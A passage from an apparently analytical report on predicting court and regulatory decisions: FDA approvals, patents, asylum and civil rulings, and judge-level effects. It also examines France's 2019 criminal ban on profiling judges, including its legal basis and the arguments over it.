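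The trials started between 1990 and January 2021, long before OpenAI released the models, so the training data probably included many of the FDA's decisions. The abstract mentions no check for this, and Fezzi's results suggest that models recognise most cancer trials. The researchers also tested the models with FDA guidance as background, some of which may be newer than the decisions. A trial paper can be legitimate input if it appears before the FDA decides, but a test on newer drugs would be needed to show how much of the 95 per cent comes from forecasting.

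*DrugReasoner*, a small fine-tuned Llama model, labels a molecule "approved" or "unapproved" by comparing it with the most similar approved and unapproved molecules, without using trial papers. A molecule's structure is known long before any decision, but the similar molecules may have been approved later than the molecule being assessed. Without a split by date, the task is classification rather than forecasting, and an "unapproved" molecule may just not have been approved yet.

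### One filed application, step by step

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes how a team of language-model agents forecast the FDA's decision on one drug, zilurgisertib, for a rare disease in which soft tissue turns to bone. The agents made their forecast on 24 September 2026, two days before the FDA's deadline, so all their inputs existed before the deadline and they could not have been trained on the result.

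The agents began with the FDA's approval rate so far that year, which they put at about 85 per cent. Evidence about the drug then lowered their estimate to 62 per cent, with 34 per cent for a refusal and 4 per cent for an extension. They compared the drug with Sohonos, which the FDA had approved based on a weaker study that used a similar measure of bone growth.

They then considered that no decision had yet become public. They judged this silence slightly less likely if the FDA was going to approve the drug (0.85) than if it was going to refuse (0.95). Multiplying each estimate by the matching likelihood gives

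Approval: 0.62 × 0.85 = 0.53

Refusal: 0.34 × 0.95 = 0.32

After the agents rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, the chance of approval was 59 per cent and the chance of refusal was 36 per cent.

If the agents had begun at 70 per cent, close to the FDA's figures for first-round approvals, and given all the other evidence the same weight, they would have ended at about 38 per cent and forecast a refusal. It is unclear which starting point is right. The 85 per cent figure may include drugs on their second or third attempt, whose makers have already had a chance to fix the problems, and companies may publicise approvals more readily than refusals. One forecast cannot settle this, but scoring a few dozen similar forecasts against a constant 70 per cent could.

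Prediction markets also provide dated probabilities. Mukherjee (2026), in *Prediction markets are putting a price on pharma’s secrets*, reports that betting has spread to the outcomes of clinical trials, and warns drug companies that they may need to watch outside partners as well as their own staff. Statisticians and contractors may learn a trial's result before the public and trade on it, as court clerks may in markets on rulings.

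### Patents and the people who examine them

A patent application describes an invention and ends with claims, which define what the inventor wants the exclusive right to make, use or sell. An examiner compares the claims with earlier inventions and decides whether the claimed invention is new, not obvious and clearly described. Models tested on the Harvard dataset predict the examiner's decision from the abstract or the claims, and are scored on accuracy.

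The input largely passes the leakage test because the texts come from the patent office's application files, not from granted patents, whose claims have usually changed during examination. A model trained on granted patents could learn the style of claims that an examiner had already narrowed, much as models trained on court judgments learn how judges write once they have decided.

Whether a patent application was accepted or rejected is a harder label to interpret. An American examiner's rejection rarely ends an application, because the applicant can amend the claims and try again, or appeal. Most unsuccessful applications end when the applicant gives up. A "rejected" application may therefore be one that an examiner would have allowed with narrower claims, or one that the applicant could no longer afford to pursue. An "accepted" application may protect much less than the inventor originally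 asked for, so a model that forecasts acceptance does not forecast whether the patent will be worth having.

The researchers downloaded the outcomes in February 2021, but the dataset includes applications filed as late as December 2018. The latest had been with the office for little more than two years, and examination often takes longer. The most recent applications with outcomes are therefore the ones decided quickly, as in the Novartis competition. One remedy is to test only on years for which nearly every application has an outcome.

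Patent examiners, like asylum judges, also differ in how often they allow applications. An applicant does not choose the examiner and normally learns who it is only after filing. Using the examiner's past allowance rate is therefore leakage in a forecast meant to help an inventor decide whether to file. The rate is legitimate information in a forecast made after a first rejection, when the inventor is deciding whether to amend the claims or give up.

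Accuracy on patents should also be compared with that of always predicting the more common outcome within each field of technology, because allowance rates vary between fields. A model can beat a single baseline for all patents by recognising the field from the vocabulary of the claims, without learning anything about whether an invention is new.

Disputes over granted patents can go to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a panel of judges within the patent office. A challenger files a petition that sets out the earlier inventions and the arguments, and the owner can reply before the board decides whether to open a review. If it does, it normally has a year to rule. The petition and reply are usually public and exist before the decision, so they suit forecasting better than the board's final opinions. But many parties settle before a ruling, so a model trained on final rulings would be of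 little use for estimating a challenger's chances on the day of filing.

### Domain-name disputes

A company can file a complaint against someone who has registered a web address that resembles its trademark. It has to show that the address is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder of the address has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A panel of one or three experts decides, usually within a few months, and publishes its reasons.

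Branting and colleagues, who also studied complaints against lawyers, used these decisions to develop methods for explaining predictions because the decisions are numerous, short and similar in layout. They labelled passages in a small sample by hand and used software to apply the labels to similar passages in other decisions. The labels can help a reader see which findings go with which outcomes.

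The texts are the panels' own decisions, though, so a high score measures how well a model classifies decisions already made. When a panel writes that the holder "has no connection with the trademark", it has already decided one of the three questions. A forecast would have to use the complaint and any response, which panels summarise but do not normally publish in full.

Complainants win most domain-name disputes, and many domain holders never reply. A model that predicts "transfer" nearly every time would therefore score well but be of little use to a trademark lawyer. The useful test is whether a model can identify the few complaints that fail.

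### Interest rates, rules, mergers and enforcement

Some regulatory decisions are too rare or too distinctive to provide thousands of similar cases. The US Federal Reserve schedules eight meetings a year to set interest rates, or 80 in a decade. If a model forecast 80 per cent of those decisions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy would be more than 4 percentage points. The decisions are also not independent, because the committee often moves rates in the same direction several times in a row.

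Financial markets set a demanding baseline. Traders buy and sell futures contracts tied to the average interest rate in a given month. If everyone expects either no change or a cut of a quarter of a point, then, for the period after the meeting,

Chance of a cut = (current rate − rate implied by the contract) / 0.25

If the current rate is 4.00 per cent and the contract implies 3.95 per cent, the chance of a quarter-point cut is 20 per cent. This estimate is approximate because traders may also pay extra for protection against a surprise. Central bankers often signal their intentions in speeches, so the market has usually priced in the decision by the day before a meeting. A model with 90 per cent accuracy may be worse than the market, and a fair comparison would score both on the same day, several weeks before the meeting.

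Researchers can also ask language models to play the members of a committee, as The Economist does with Supreme Court justices. Simulations of past meetings are prone to leakage, because the model may remember the decision and the prompt may include economic figures the committee did not have. Governments revise their estimates of growth and employment for months or years afterwards, so a test should use the figures as first published. It should also leave out the committee's minutes, which come out weeks after the meeting.

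American agencies usually publish a draft rule, invite comments, and then issue a final rule, change the draft or drop it. Often no deadline applies, and a rule that is not final after three years may still become final in the fourth. A forecast therefore needs a date, such as "final within two years", and a test should include proposals that were still pending. A new administration may also abandon its predecessor's drafts, so randomly splitting proposals into training and test sets would let a model learn from other proposals dropped after the same election.

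In merger reviews, companies often abandon a deal when a regulator signals that it will object, so a list of formal prohibitions misses many of the regulator's successes. Share prices give a running forecast. If a buyer has offered $50 a share, and investors think the price would fall to $30 without the deal, then

Chance of completion = (current price − 30) / (50 − 30)

A current price of $46 implies an 80 per cent chance that the deal will close. That estimate depends on the guess that the shares would fall to $30 if the deal failed. It also covers every reason a deal might fail, including financing problems and a shareholder vote. A model of the regulator's decision has to separate these reasons, and so does anyone who labels past deals for training.

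The public record is least complete for enforcement cases. Regulators announce the firms they penalise but often don't disclose those they investigated and left alone, and violations that nobody noticed are missing entirely. A model trained on announced cases can estimate the size of a penalty once a regulator has acted, but not how likely the regulator is to act. Agencies that use their own models to choose whom to inspect have better data, but those choices also affect which cases the models are later trained on.

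## How much the identity of the judge predicts

American immigration judges, like patent examiners, are agency officials who differ in how often they grant applications. Knowing which judge has a case might therefore improve a forecast based only on the facts. The size of that improvement also matters for fairness, since two people with the same claim should get the same answer from any judge.

### Separating the judge from the cases

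A judge who seldom rules for claimants may be strict or receive weak claims. Random assignment is the best way to tell these explanations apart. In Minnesota's federal district court, a computer draws each new case's judge from a virtual deck of cards, according to *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (Mahari and Lera, 2024). Over many cases, each judge should get a similar mix of strong and weak claims.

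Researchers can compare forecasts made with and without the judge's identity. Suppose two asylum judges hear equal numbers of similar cases, and one grants 10 per cent of applications and the other 60 per cent. A forecaster who always predicted a denial would be right 65 per cent of the time. One who knew which judge had each case would predict a denial from the first judge and a grant from the second, and would be right 75 per cent of the time.

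Accuracy can miss real differences between judges, though. If the second judge granted 45 per cent, "denied" would be the best forecast for both. Knowing the judge would then not raise accuracy, but it would improve the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.17.

Many judges have too few cases for a reliable estimate. If plaintiffs win 25 per cent of all cases, they could easily win between 11 and 39 per cent of the cases before a typical judge who has heard 40. For a typical judge with 400 cases, the range narrows to between 21 and 29 per cent. A study that tests hundreds of judges will also find some who look unusual by chance, so researchers have to correct for the number of tests.

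### American asylum rulings

Immigration judges work for the Justice Department and decide whether asylum applicants have a well-founded fear of persecution. Their denial rates vary widely, even among judges in the same city hearing applicants of the same nationality. The examples below come from TRAC's *Nationality and Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions*, an older analysis by a research group that collects government records.

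| Applicants | Decisions | Judges | Lowest denial rate | Highest denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, New York | 24,164 | 34 | 7% | 93% |
| Haitian, Miami | 12,229 | 25 | 33% | 99% |
| Colombian, Miami | 11,060 | 22 | 16% | 97% |
| Chinese, Chicago | 345 | 3 | 67% | 78% |

Luck could explain much of the gap in Chicago, where judges averaged about 115 cases each, but it cannot explain the gap in New York, where they averaged about 700.

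Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017), in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, examined what an applicant could forecast on the day a case opens. They trained random forests on 482,000 records and tested them on another 120,500. Only 35 per cent of applicants won asylum, so always predicting a denial would be right 65 per cent of the time.

| Input | Accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
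| Nationality and language | 70% | 14% |
| Judge | 71% | 18% |
| Judge and nationality | 76% | 33% |
| Judge, nationality and date of the notice that opens the case | 78% | 37% |
| All first-day information | 82% | 47% |

The abstract reports 80 per cent accuracy from the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality alone, but the paper's detailed results put that figure at 76 per cent. Reaching 82 per cent required all the other inputs as well, including the court, the type of case, whether the applicant had a lawyer, and the judge's gender and career. Some applicants may have found a lawyer only after their case opened, so whether they had one might not always be known on the first day.

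The 71 per cent for the judge alone also partly reflects location. A model can roughly infer where a case is from the judge's identity, and judges in New York State granted 51 per cent of applications, against 23 per cent in Florida. Using only what seems to be the hearing location gave 67 per cent. The paper describes no split by date either, so the models may have learned from rulings made after those in the test.

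Dunn and colleagues also found that the most predictable judges held fewer hearings before ruling, and suspect that some of them make snap judgments. But a judge who grants 10 per cent of applications is 90 per cent predictable even if he or she studies every file closely. The researchers accept that grant rates explain some of the pattern, though they found that predictability also varied between judges with similar rates.

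### Forecasts on the day of the hearing

*Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?* (Chen and Eagel, 2017) covers 492,903 hearings before 441 judges between 1981 and 2013. Chen and Eagel trained their model on all decisions up to the end of one year and used it to forecast those of the next. They used information available up to the hearing, including the judge's recent rulings, the news and the weather.

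The paper's headline result is 82 per cent accuracy by 2013. Over the whole period, its counts of right and wrong forecasts give an accuracy of 78 per cent, against 75 per cent for always predicting a denial. The model was still useful for identifying cases likely to be denied. Its forecasts of denial were right 91 per cent of the time, but its forecasts of grants only 55 per cent.

Some inputs contained leakage. The most important one, the judge's average grant rate, included rulings the judge made after the case being predicted. When Chen and Eagel removed such inputs, accuracy averaged 79 per cent across the years. The judge's previous five decisions remained among the most useful inputs.

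The researchers trace about 40 per cent of the errors to applicants at one New York court whom they identify as being from Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. That would be some 43,000 hearings. In Dunn and colleagues' similar data, only China has that many cases, so the researchers may have misread the country code. If the applicants were Chinese, the errors would be easy to understand, because New York's judges disagreed so much about Chinese applicants.

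### Strict judges or weak cases?

These results are consistent with arbitrary differences between judges, but they do not prove that judges ignore the merits. Two judges could rank applicants in the same order but require different amounts of evidence. The outcome would then depend on the merits for applicants at either end of the ranking and on the judge for those in the middle, who would still have good reason to call the result arbitrary.

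In *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) analysed nearly six million immigration proceedings. They compared each decision with others on applicants of the same nationality, in the same court and the same five-year period. Their measures of politics and of differences between judges explained 58.5 per cent of the variation in decisions, so they conclude that asylum depends mostly on politics and the judge instead of the merits. But their data contained nothing on the merits, so they could not measure how much the merits matter.

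Their measure of consistency is also hard to interpret. It is the average share of other judges' decisions in similar cases that match the judge's own. Even if every judge applied the same standard and granted a share g of similar applications, two decisions picked at random would match only this often:

Expected agreement = g² + (1 − g)²

With a grant rate of 35 per cent, perfectly consistent judges would score about 0.55. A low score may therefore mean only that the claims in a group differed in strength.

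Better evidence comes from a 2016 review by the US Government Accountability Office, described by Raman and colleagues, which found that judges differed even after accounting for the court and the type of case. Random assignment of cases to judges also supports this conclusion, but the asylum studies mostly rely on earlier work to show that assignment is random and don't test it themselves. If it isn't, a judge who hears mainly detained applicants may get weaker or less well-prepared cases than a colleague in the same city.

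*The Judge Variable*, by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, suggests that cases are not always assigned evenly among judges. It compares three asylum judges who granted many applications with three who granted few or none. Children and LGBT applicants went disproportionately to the strict judges, and similar applicants did much better before the lenient ones. But if the court assigned cases unevenly, the lenient judges may have received stronger claims. The researchers also picked the six judges for their extreme records, so the gap is weak evidence about typical judges.

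Differences in caseload could explain modest gaps between judges, but they seem unlikely to explain denial rates of 7 and 93 per cent for the same nationality in the same city.

### What a judge's early citations predict

Mahari and Lera studied 112,312 civil cases in American federal district courts, decided by 2,394 judges between 1880 and 2018. They tested whether cases were randomly assigned to judges by checking whether any judge received an unusual share of one type of case, such as civil rights or contract, in a given decade. Only 0.7 per cent of 18,355 such tests showed a clear departure from chance. This is consistent with random assignment, although the case types are broad and the correction for so many tests makes small departures hard to detect.

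Plaintiffs won about 25 per cent of cases overall, but their win rate was significantly above or below that for 38 per cent of judges, compared with the roughly 10 per cent of judges expected by chance. One judge sided with plaintiffs in 107 of 158 cases and another in 20 of 330. Some of these differences come from region and period.

Random assignment makes the cases filed before each judge comparable, but not necessarily the cases each judge decides. The dataset leaves out cases with an unknown outcome, most of which are probably settlements. If defendants quickly settle strong claims when they draw a judge who favours plaintiffs, the claims left for that judge to decide will be weaker than average. The recorded win rates could then understate the differences between judges, though other settlement patterns could exaggerate them.

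The researchers forecast each judge's later rulings from the precedents the judge cited in the first tenth of his or her cases. They counted citations to the most popular precedents of the time, compressed these counts into 30 numbers per judge, and gave them to boosted trees together with the date and the region. On test sets with equal numbers of wins and losses, accuracy exceeded 65 per cent only for the most confident forecasts. Models that used the judge's past win rate, workload, gender and party did about as well, at 56 to 65 per cent depending on the type of case.

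The main results do not include a model with only the date and region, so it is unclear how much the citations add. The citations may also partly indicate the period. Judges who often cited two 1986 Supreme Court rulings that made it easier to end a lawsuit without a trial tended to rule against plaintiffs. But only judges who started fairly recently could have cited those rulings early in their careers, and plaintiffs' win rates had been falling in most types of case.

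The evidence is even weaker for individual judges. Of 224 judges with enough test cases, the model predicted 22 better than chance, when luck alone would produce about 11. After correcting for this, Mahari and Lera estimate that 6 to 8 per cent of judges are predictable and that about 50 sitting judges may systematically rely on factors outside the case. The figure of 50 assumes that the 224 judges, some of whom served long ago, are typical of current ones. Mahari and Lera also report in their methods section that 26 per cent of judges fell outside the range expected by chance, but the counts in the main text come to 11 per cent.

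### Strasbourg from surnames alone

The nine-article study of the European Court of Human Rights also trained a model on only the surnames of the judges who heard each case. The model was right 65 per cent of the time on average, in a balanced set where guessing would be right half the time. The study concludes that the judges influence the decision to a large extent.

A model could predict 65 per cent of outcomes from judges' surnames even if every judge voted identically, because the court does not assign judges to cases at random. The judge elected for the accused country always sits on the case, so the model can infer from the surnames which government is involved. It can also infer a rough date, since judges serve for limited periods. It could then learn which countries lost most often and when.

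A fair test would first train a model on the country and the year, then measure how much adding the other judges' names improves its forecasts. It would also need each judge's vote, because the study used only the chamber's overall result. Applicants may need the forecast before they know which judges will sit.

### One model for each French judge

In *The Judge Variable*, Guillaume Zambrano tested whether models trained on a single judge's rulings do better than a general model. He used French appeals about where children should live after their parents separate, because the law gives judges few firm rules. The data covered 18,937 rulings, one for each child, from 10,306 cases. Courts placed 67 per cent of the children with the mother, 22 per cent with the father and 10 per cent with both.

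Zambrano trained a separate model on the rulings of each of the thirteen presiding judges who had more than 300, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. The best single-judge model had a macro-F1 of 0.93, against 0.83 for the best general model.

Those two scores come from different cases, the first from 63 rulings by one judge and the second from 2,376 rulings by many judges. In another run on the same 63 rulings, the general model scored 0.89 and the judge-specific model 0.87. Zambrano also made a fairer comparison by testing both kinds of model on each judge's cases.

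| Type of model | Judges for whom their own model did better | Average lead in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 | 0.05 |
| Boosted trees | 9 of 13 | 0.03 |
| Support vector machine | 9 of 13 | 0.06 |

The judge-specific models' lead of 0.03 to 0.06 over the general model is modest, and siblings split between the training and test sets could account for it. Each case contains almost two rulings on average, usually with the same parents, facts and result. The test sets contain exactly a fifth of each judge's rulings, rounded up, which suggests that Zambrano divided the children at random without keeping families together. If so, a child in the test set from a family of two would have an 80 per cent chance of having their sibling in the training set of that judge's model. The general model never trained on those families, so it would not have this advantage.

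The lead could also reflect the local court or the judge's writing. A language model, Llama 3.3, extracted the facts from the rulings, so a model trained on one judge could learn which facts that judge tends to mention before siding with the father. Zambrano chose facts that the parties would know beforehand, such as their jobs and housing, but checked only the extracted outcomes, not the facts, against human annotations.

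The most useful inputs were what each parent asked for and what the child wanted. Removing them lowered macro-F1 by as much as 0.30. French civil judges may rule only on what the parties request, so the parents' requests often limit the outcomes the judge can choose.

Vaudaux, Bazzoli and colleagues (2023) found custody rulings much harder to predict. For *Pretrained Language Models v. Court Ruling Predictions*, they labelled every passage of 987 appeal rulings by hand and removed those that gave the decision. Their best model was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for always predicting the mother. People who read the same facts and reasons were right 89 to 96 per cent of the time, so the text still contained strong clues that the models missed. Llama 3.3 is much more capable than those models, and it may have carried some of these clues into Zambrano's data.

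French law forbids using judges' names to profile them, so Zambrano replaced each name with a French dictionary word. He processed the parts of each document that contain names separately from the parts that contain outcomes, and matched them only by file name. The paper still lists each judge's court, years of service and number of cases, which might let a local lawyer identify some of them.

### Judge statistics for sale

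Lawyers in the United States can buy statistics on named judges. LexisNexis's Lex Machina and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, for example, report how judges have ruled on particular types of motion and how long they took. These figures are mostly counts of past decisions from court records. A lawyer who treats a judge's past rate as a client's chance of success is using them as a forecast. None of the studies above tested a commercial product for this use.

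The studies do suggest what a buyer should check. Suppose a judge has granted 12 of 20 motions to dismiss, or 60 per cent, in a court where the average is 45 per cent. With so few cases, the judge's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38 to 82 per cent. A better estimate combines the judge's record with the court's:

Estimated rate = (judge's grants + k × court's rate) / (judge's cases + k)

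Here k sets how many cases the court's average counts for, and a vendor could choose it by testing which value best forecasts later rulings. If k is 20, the estimate is 52.5 per cent, halfway between the court's average and the judge's own record. For a judge with 600 grants in 1,000 cases, the estimate would stay close to 60 per cent.

A vendor could show that its figures have predictive value by publishing a test on later cases against a baseline that uses only the court, the year and the type of motion. The judge's record is worth paying for only if it improves on that baseline. No company could lawfully build the same service around named French judges.

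## France's ban on profiling judges

France lets anyone read and reuse published court decisions, which usually name the judges, but it is a crime to use those names to study how a judge decides. In *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), the legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen describe France as the first country to ban such research explicitly.

### How the ban came about

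French courts used to publish only decisions of particular interest. The Law for a Digital Republic, of 7 October 2016, required them to put nearly all their decisions online free of charge, eventually about two million a year. Members of parliament added this requirement by amendment, without anyone first studying its likely effects, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025), written by a working group under the retired judge Daniel Ludet.

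Also in 2016, the lawyer and machine learning expert Michaël Benesty published a comparison of French judges' asylum rulings. Some judges had rejected almost every application and others very few. According to Langford and Madsen, judges did not comment on the analysis when they received it in advance, but reacted quickly once they learned of SupraLegem, a free website where anyone could see the differences. Lower-court judges sent Benesty many emails, and a union of administrative judges published critical articles. Langford and Madsen call the evidence of bias compelling because the sample was large and courts assigned cases at random, but they cite no test of whether the assignment was random.

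In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, one of the site's two creators, writing as pommedeterresautee, describes the site as a side project for tax research that tagged each decision with its court, topic and winner, and denies intending to score judges. The judges' unions still cited the site as proof that profiling was a real danger.

An official mission under the law professor Loïc Cadiet reported in 2017 on how to open court decisions to the public. The Union syndicale des magistrats (USM), the largest judges' union, warned the mission that the media and judges' own superiors might use individual statistics to put pressure on them. One union of administrative judges wanted judges' names left out of the published decisions. Another feared that people would label judges "for" or "against" foreigners and try to have them removed from cases. The Syndicat de la magistrature disagreed, arguing that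 judges should not hide. The mission identified the profiling of judges as a main risk of opening decisions to the public.

The Senate voted for a text meant to prevent readers from identifying any judge, according to the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025). The National Assembly returned to the government's version, which kept judges' names unless publishing them threatened someone's safety or privacy.

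The ban made that choice easier to accept. Terlier, Forteza and colleagues proposed it in November 2018, in *Amendement No 1425*, on behalf of the governing party, La République en Marche. They wanted to prevent rankings that would show, for example, that one judge was harsher than another, or sided with women more often than with men. A companion text, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 1448*, removed the mention of judges and clerks from a passage of the report attached to the bill and promised a ban on profiling them. A committee amendment in the Assemblée nationale would have barred all reuse of judges' names, but it did not become law.

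### The rule and its penalties

Article 33 of the justice reform law of 23 March 2019 added the ban to two codes. Article L.111-13 of the code on the organisation of the courts covers civil and criminal courts, and article L.10 of the code of administrative justice covers the courts that hear disputes with the state. Both articles prohibit reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices.

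This wording is very broad. The rule could apply to a tool whose maker had no interest in judges, because it covers effects as well as aims. "Real or supposed" means the rule bans accurate statistics as well as false ones. "Analyse" could include a simple count of past rulings, and "predict" covers any forecast that uses the judge's name. The rule applies whether or not anyone uses a computer, makes money or publishes the result, with no exception for researchers or journalists.

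The penalties for breaking the ban are those of article 226-18 of the criminal code, which punishes collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or illegal means with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 300,000 euros. A court can add the further penalties in articles 226-24 and 226-31, and the sanctions in France's data protection law also apply. Companies risk fines up to five times higher, or 1.5 million euros (Shefet 2020, *Profiling of judges*). Shefet wrote in April 2020 that the ban had not yet taken effect because the government had not issued the necessary decree. The government issued a decree on publishing decisions that June.

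The ban is much stricter than European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone and allows it under certain conditions. French law makes it a crime to profile a judge from published decisions, even by hand.

### The Constitutional Council's reasoning

Before the law took effect, members of the National Assembly asked the Constitutional Council, which checks whether laws respect the constitution, to strike down the ban. They argued that the ban violated equality before the law and the right to a fair trial, because knowing more about how judges rule would make litigants more equal.

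The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the ban in its decision of 21 March 2019. It reasoned that parliament wanted to stop people from using the data in published decisions to profile judges and clerks. Such profiles could lead to pressure on them, or to parties choosing their court strategically, and either could alter how the justice system works. The Council found that the ban created no unjustified distinction between litigants and did not upset the balance between the parties' rights.

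The Council explained its decision briefly and only partly answered the equality argument. The ban formally treats all litigants alike, but some already have lawyers who know the judges. The Council accepted that profiles could cause pressure or strategic choices of court, but cited no evidence that they had.

The deputies did not argue that the ban violated freedom of expression, although they raised that right against other parts of article 33. The Council declared the ban consistent with the constitution as a whole, but discussed only equality and fair trial. Its approval covered only the sentence that contains the ban, not the next sentence, which sets the penalties. A defendant might therefore still be able to argue that five years in prison is out of proportion to the offence.

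Langford and Madsen think the ban would fail under article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that states may protect judges from destructive and unfounded attacks, so France could show a legitimate aim. But it would also have to show that the restriction was necessary, proportionate and clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids. A ban on all analysis of named judges would be hard to justify by those standards. The Strasbourg court might give some weight to the French tradition that a court speaks as an institution rather than as individual judges.

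### What remains legal

The cases below apply the wording of the ban and the Council's explanation of it. There seem to be no convictions to show how a French court would interpret either one.

Suppose a company reports that one appeal court reduces unfair dismissal awards in 40 per cent of cases and another in 55 per cent. This should be lawful, because the figures don't use any judge's identity. The law is less clear on a similar figure for a small court with only one family judge, because local lawyers would know which judge it described. A prosecutor could argue that the effect was to evaluate that judge. The company could reply that the ban applies only to the reuse of identity data, and that it had reused none.

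A model that forecasts outcomes from the facts, the type of claim and the court also appears to be lawful, since the ban covers only identity data. That would allow most of the forecasting methods in the research literature. Replacing judges' names with codes, as Zambrano did in his custody study, is riskier. Under the GDPR, coded data are still personal data if someone could reasonably identify the person. A French court might treat the codes as identity data, or it might decide that a study does not profile anyone if its readers cannot identify the judges.

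An academic study that names judges and compares their rulings falls within the ban's wording. Langford and Madsen argue that even traditional scholarship is covered, because legal scholars often attribute doctrines to particular judges. The Council's explanation suggests a narrower reading, under which the offence is building profiles by processing personal data and an essay on one judge's reasoning in one case would be lawful. Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing results under labels such as "Judge A" instead of judges' names. They can also sign an agreement with the Court of Cassation, which provides decisions to public researchers with redactions suited to each project. However, the law has no provision lifting the ban for researchers who sign one.

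A lawyer may keep private notes from their own hearings, because the notes don't reuse identity data from published decisions. If the lawyer downloads 300 decisions and counts how often a judge awards costs, the ban as worded covers the spreadsheet even if nobody else sees it, though prosecutors would almost never find out. The working group believes this kind of profiling goes on quietly, often starting with a search engine.

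French law lets a party request a different judge if there is reason to doubt the current one's impartiality. The organisation of lawyers who appear before the highest courts told the working group that such requests require knowledge of the judge's career. If the best evidence of bias is a pattern in past rulings, the party may have to commit an offence to prove it. A court would probably hesitate to convict someone for exercising a procedural right, but the ban has no exception for such requests.

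Shefet distinguishes ranking sites, such as The Robing Room in the United States, where users rate judges and post comments, from profiling sites, which calculate statistics from public records. The French ban targets profiling sites, but ranking sites may still break data protection rules if judges have not consented.

The law protects judges and clerks but not lawyers. In 2020 the legal database Doctrine offered subscribers statistics on named lawyers, according to Shefet, and a complaint about this was pending before CNIL, the French data protection authority. A client could therefore use published decisions to compare lawyers, subject to data protection law, but not to compare the judges who might hear the case.

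The ban's reach outside France is also uncertain. It appears in codes that govern French courts, so it probably does not cover rulings by French judges sitting on international courts. It is harder to say whether it applies to a foreign company that profiles judges in Lyon. Langford and Madsen ask whether foreign researchers risk arrest when they visit France. The working group was more concerned that French authorities could do little about offences committed from abroad.

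### The case against the ban

Critics worry most about the ban's effect on research. Scholars who are unsure whether a study is legal may choose another subject rather than risk up to five years in prison. Langford and Madsen point out that American researchers have studied individual judges since the 1940s, and that courts in many countries have tolerated such work for decades. They had reason to fear legal action themselves, because one of them had been threatened with a defamation suit over an index of arbitrators who also worked as lawyers.

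The ban may also hide unequal treatment. If one judge rejects nearly every asylum application and another accepts most similar ones, an appeal court that sees one file at a time may not notice. Asylum seekers also have fewer other ways to learn about judges than banks or insurers do. An official body could look for such patterns without publicly naming judges, but the ban prevents outsiders from checking named judges.

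An advantage remains for people who already know the judges. Suppose a court has four judges who grant 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of similar claims, and assigns cases at random. A claimant who knows nothing about them wins 50 per cent of the time on average. If the procedure allows a claimant to withdraw and refile once, one who knows the rates will keep the case with either of the two more generous judges and otherwise try again:

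Chance of winning = ½ × 70% + ½ × 50% = 60%

Published statistics would give this ten-point advantage to anyone who could obtain them. Under the ban, experienced local lawyers still have it because they know the judges from years of hearings, but newcomers and people without lawyers, who might have gained most from the statistics, do not.

### The replies

Supporters of the ban reply that publishing the figures would harm judges and spread the practice the example describes. French judges argued that publishing statistics under their names put pressure on them to rule closer to the average. The USM adds that people who put pressure on a judge rarely ask whether a ruling follows the law. A judge with unusual cases might then change correct decisions to avoid standing out. This is a serious concern, but some judges who stand out may be wrong, and pressure to explain themselves might improve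 their rulings.

Preventing parties from choosing a favorable court is a fairly weak reason for the ban. When the law gives claimants a choice, it is usually between courts rather than judges, and the ban still allows statistics by court. A company could therefore still file where claims like its own succeed most often. The ban mainly prevents parties from choosing between judges within a court, as in the refiling example above, and courts can also prevent that by changing their procedures.

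The statistical objection has more force in France than in countries where judges vote publicly. French judges often sit in panels of three, do not reveal their votes and do not publish dissents. The USM notes that the members of a criminal panel change at almost every hearing, so its results say little about the presiding judge. Suppose that judge votes to convict with probability p, and each of the two colleagues does so independently with probability q. The panel convicts if at least two vote to, so

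Panel's conviction rate = q² + 2q(1 − q) × p

If q is 50 per cent, a judge who votes to convict in 60 per cent of cases sits on panels that convict in 55 per cent, and a judge who votes to convict in 40 per cent sits on panels that convict in 45 per cent. The 20-point gap between the judges shrinks to 10 points in the panel results. Distinguishing the gap from chance would take about 50 cases per judge if their votes were public, but about 200 per judge using panel results.

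This is a good reason to distrust figures based on few panel decisions, but not a reason to ban accurate ones. It does not apply to judges who sit alone, as many do in family and immigration cases. It also means that if two presiding judges' panels differ widely after enough cases, the judges themselves probably differ even more. Parliament could have required a minimum number of cases and a margin of error instead of banning the comparison.

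Some people who work with the data think judges' names are not worth the trouble. SupraLegem's co-creator wrote that they did not improve the site's model. Knowing the judge added at most a little to forecasts of French custody appeals, but it greatly improved forecasts of American asylum cases, and SupraLegem's findings on asylum suggest that the same might be true in France. The ban therefore withholds the most useful information where judges differ, which is where a litigant has the most reason to want it.

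### Enforcement and the proposal to hide names

The working group interviewed more than 60 people and organisations in 2025 and learned of no prosecution in the six years since parliament passed the ban. Legal publishers and technology companies told it that they did not profile judges. The working group interprets the lack of prosecutions as a sign that nobody checks for violations, though it is also consistent with widespread compliance among companies that have a reputation to protect. The group found no real monitoring, and noted that anyone can now profile a judge with ordinary online tools. By July 2025 the Court of Cassation's website, Judilibre, offered about 1.3 million decisions for bulk download.

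Judges who worry about their safety can ask the president of their court to remove their names from a published decision, and can appeal a refusal. The working group found that the procedure was slow, little known among judges and applied differently from court to court. The USM says a judge's name may still appear in search engines even after a successful appeal.

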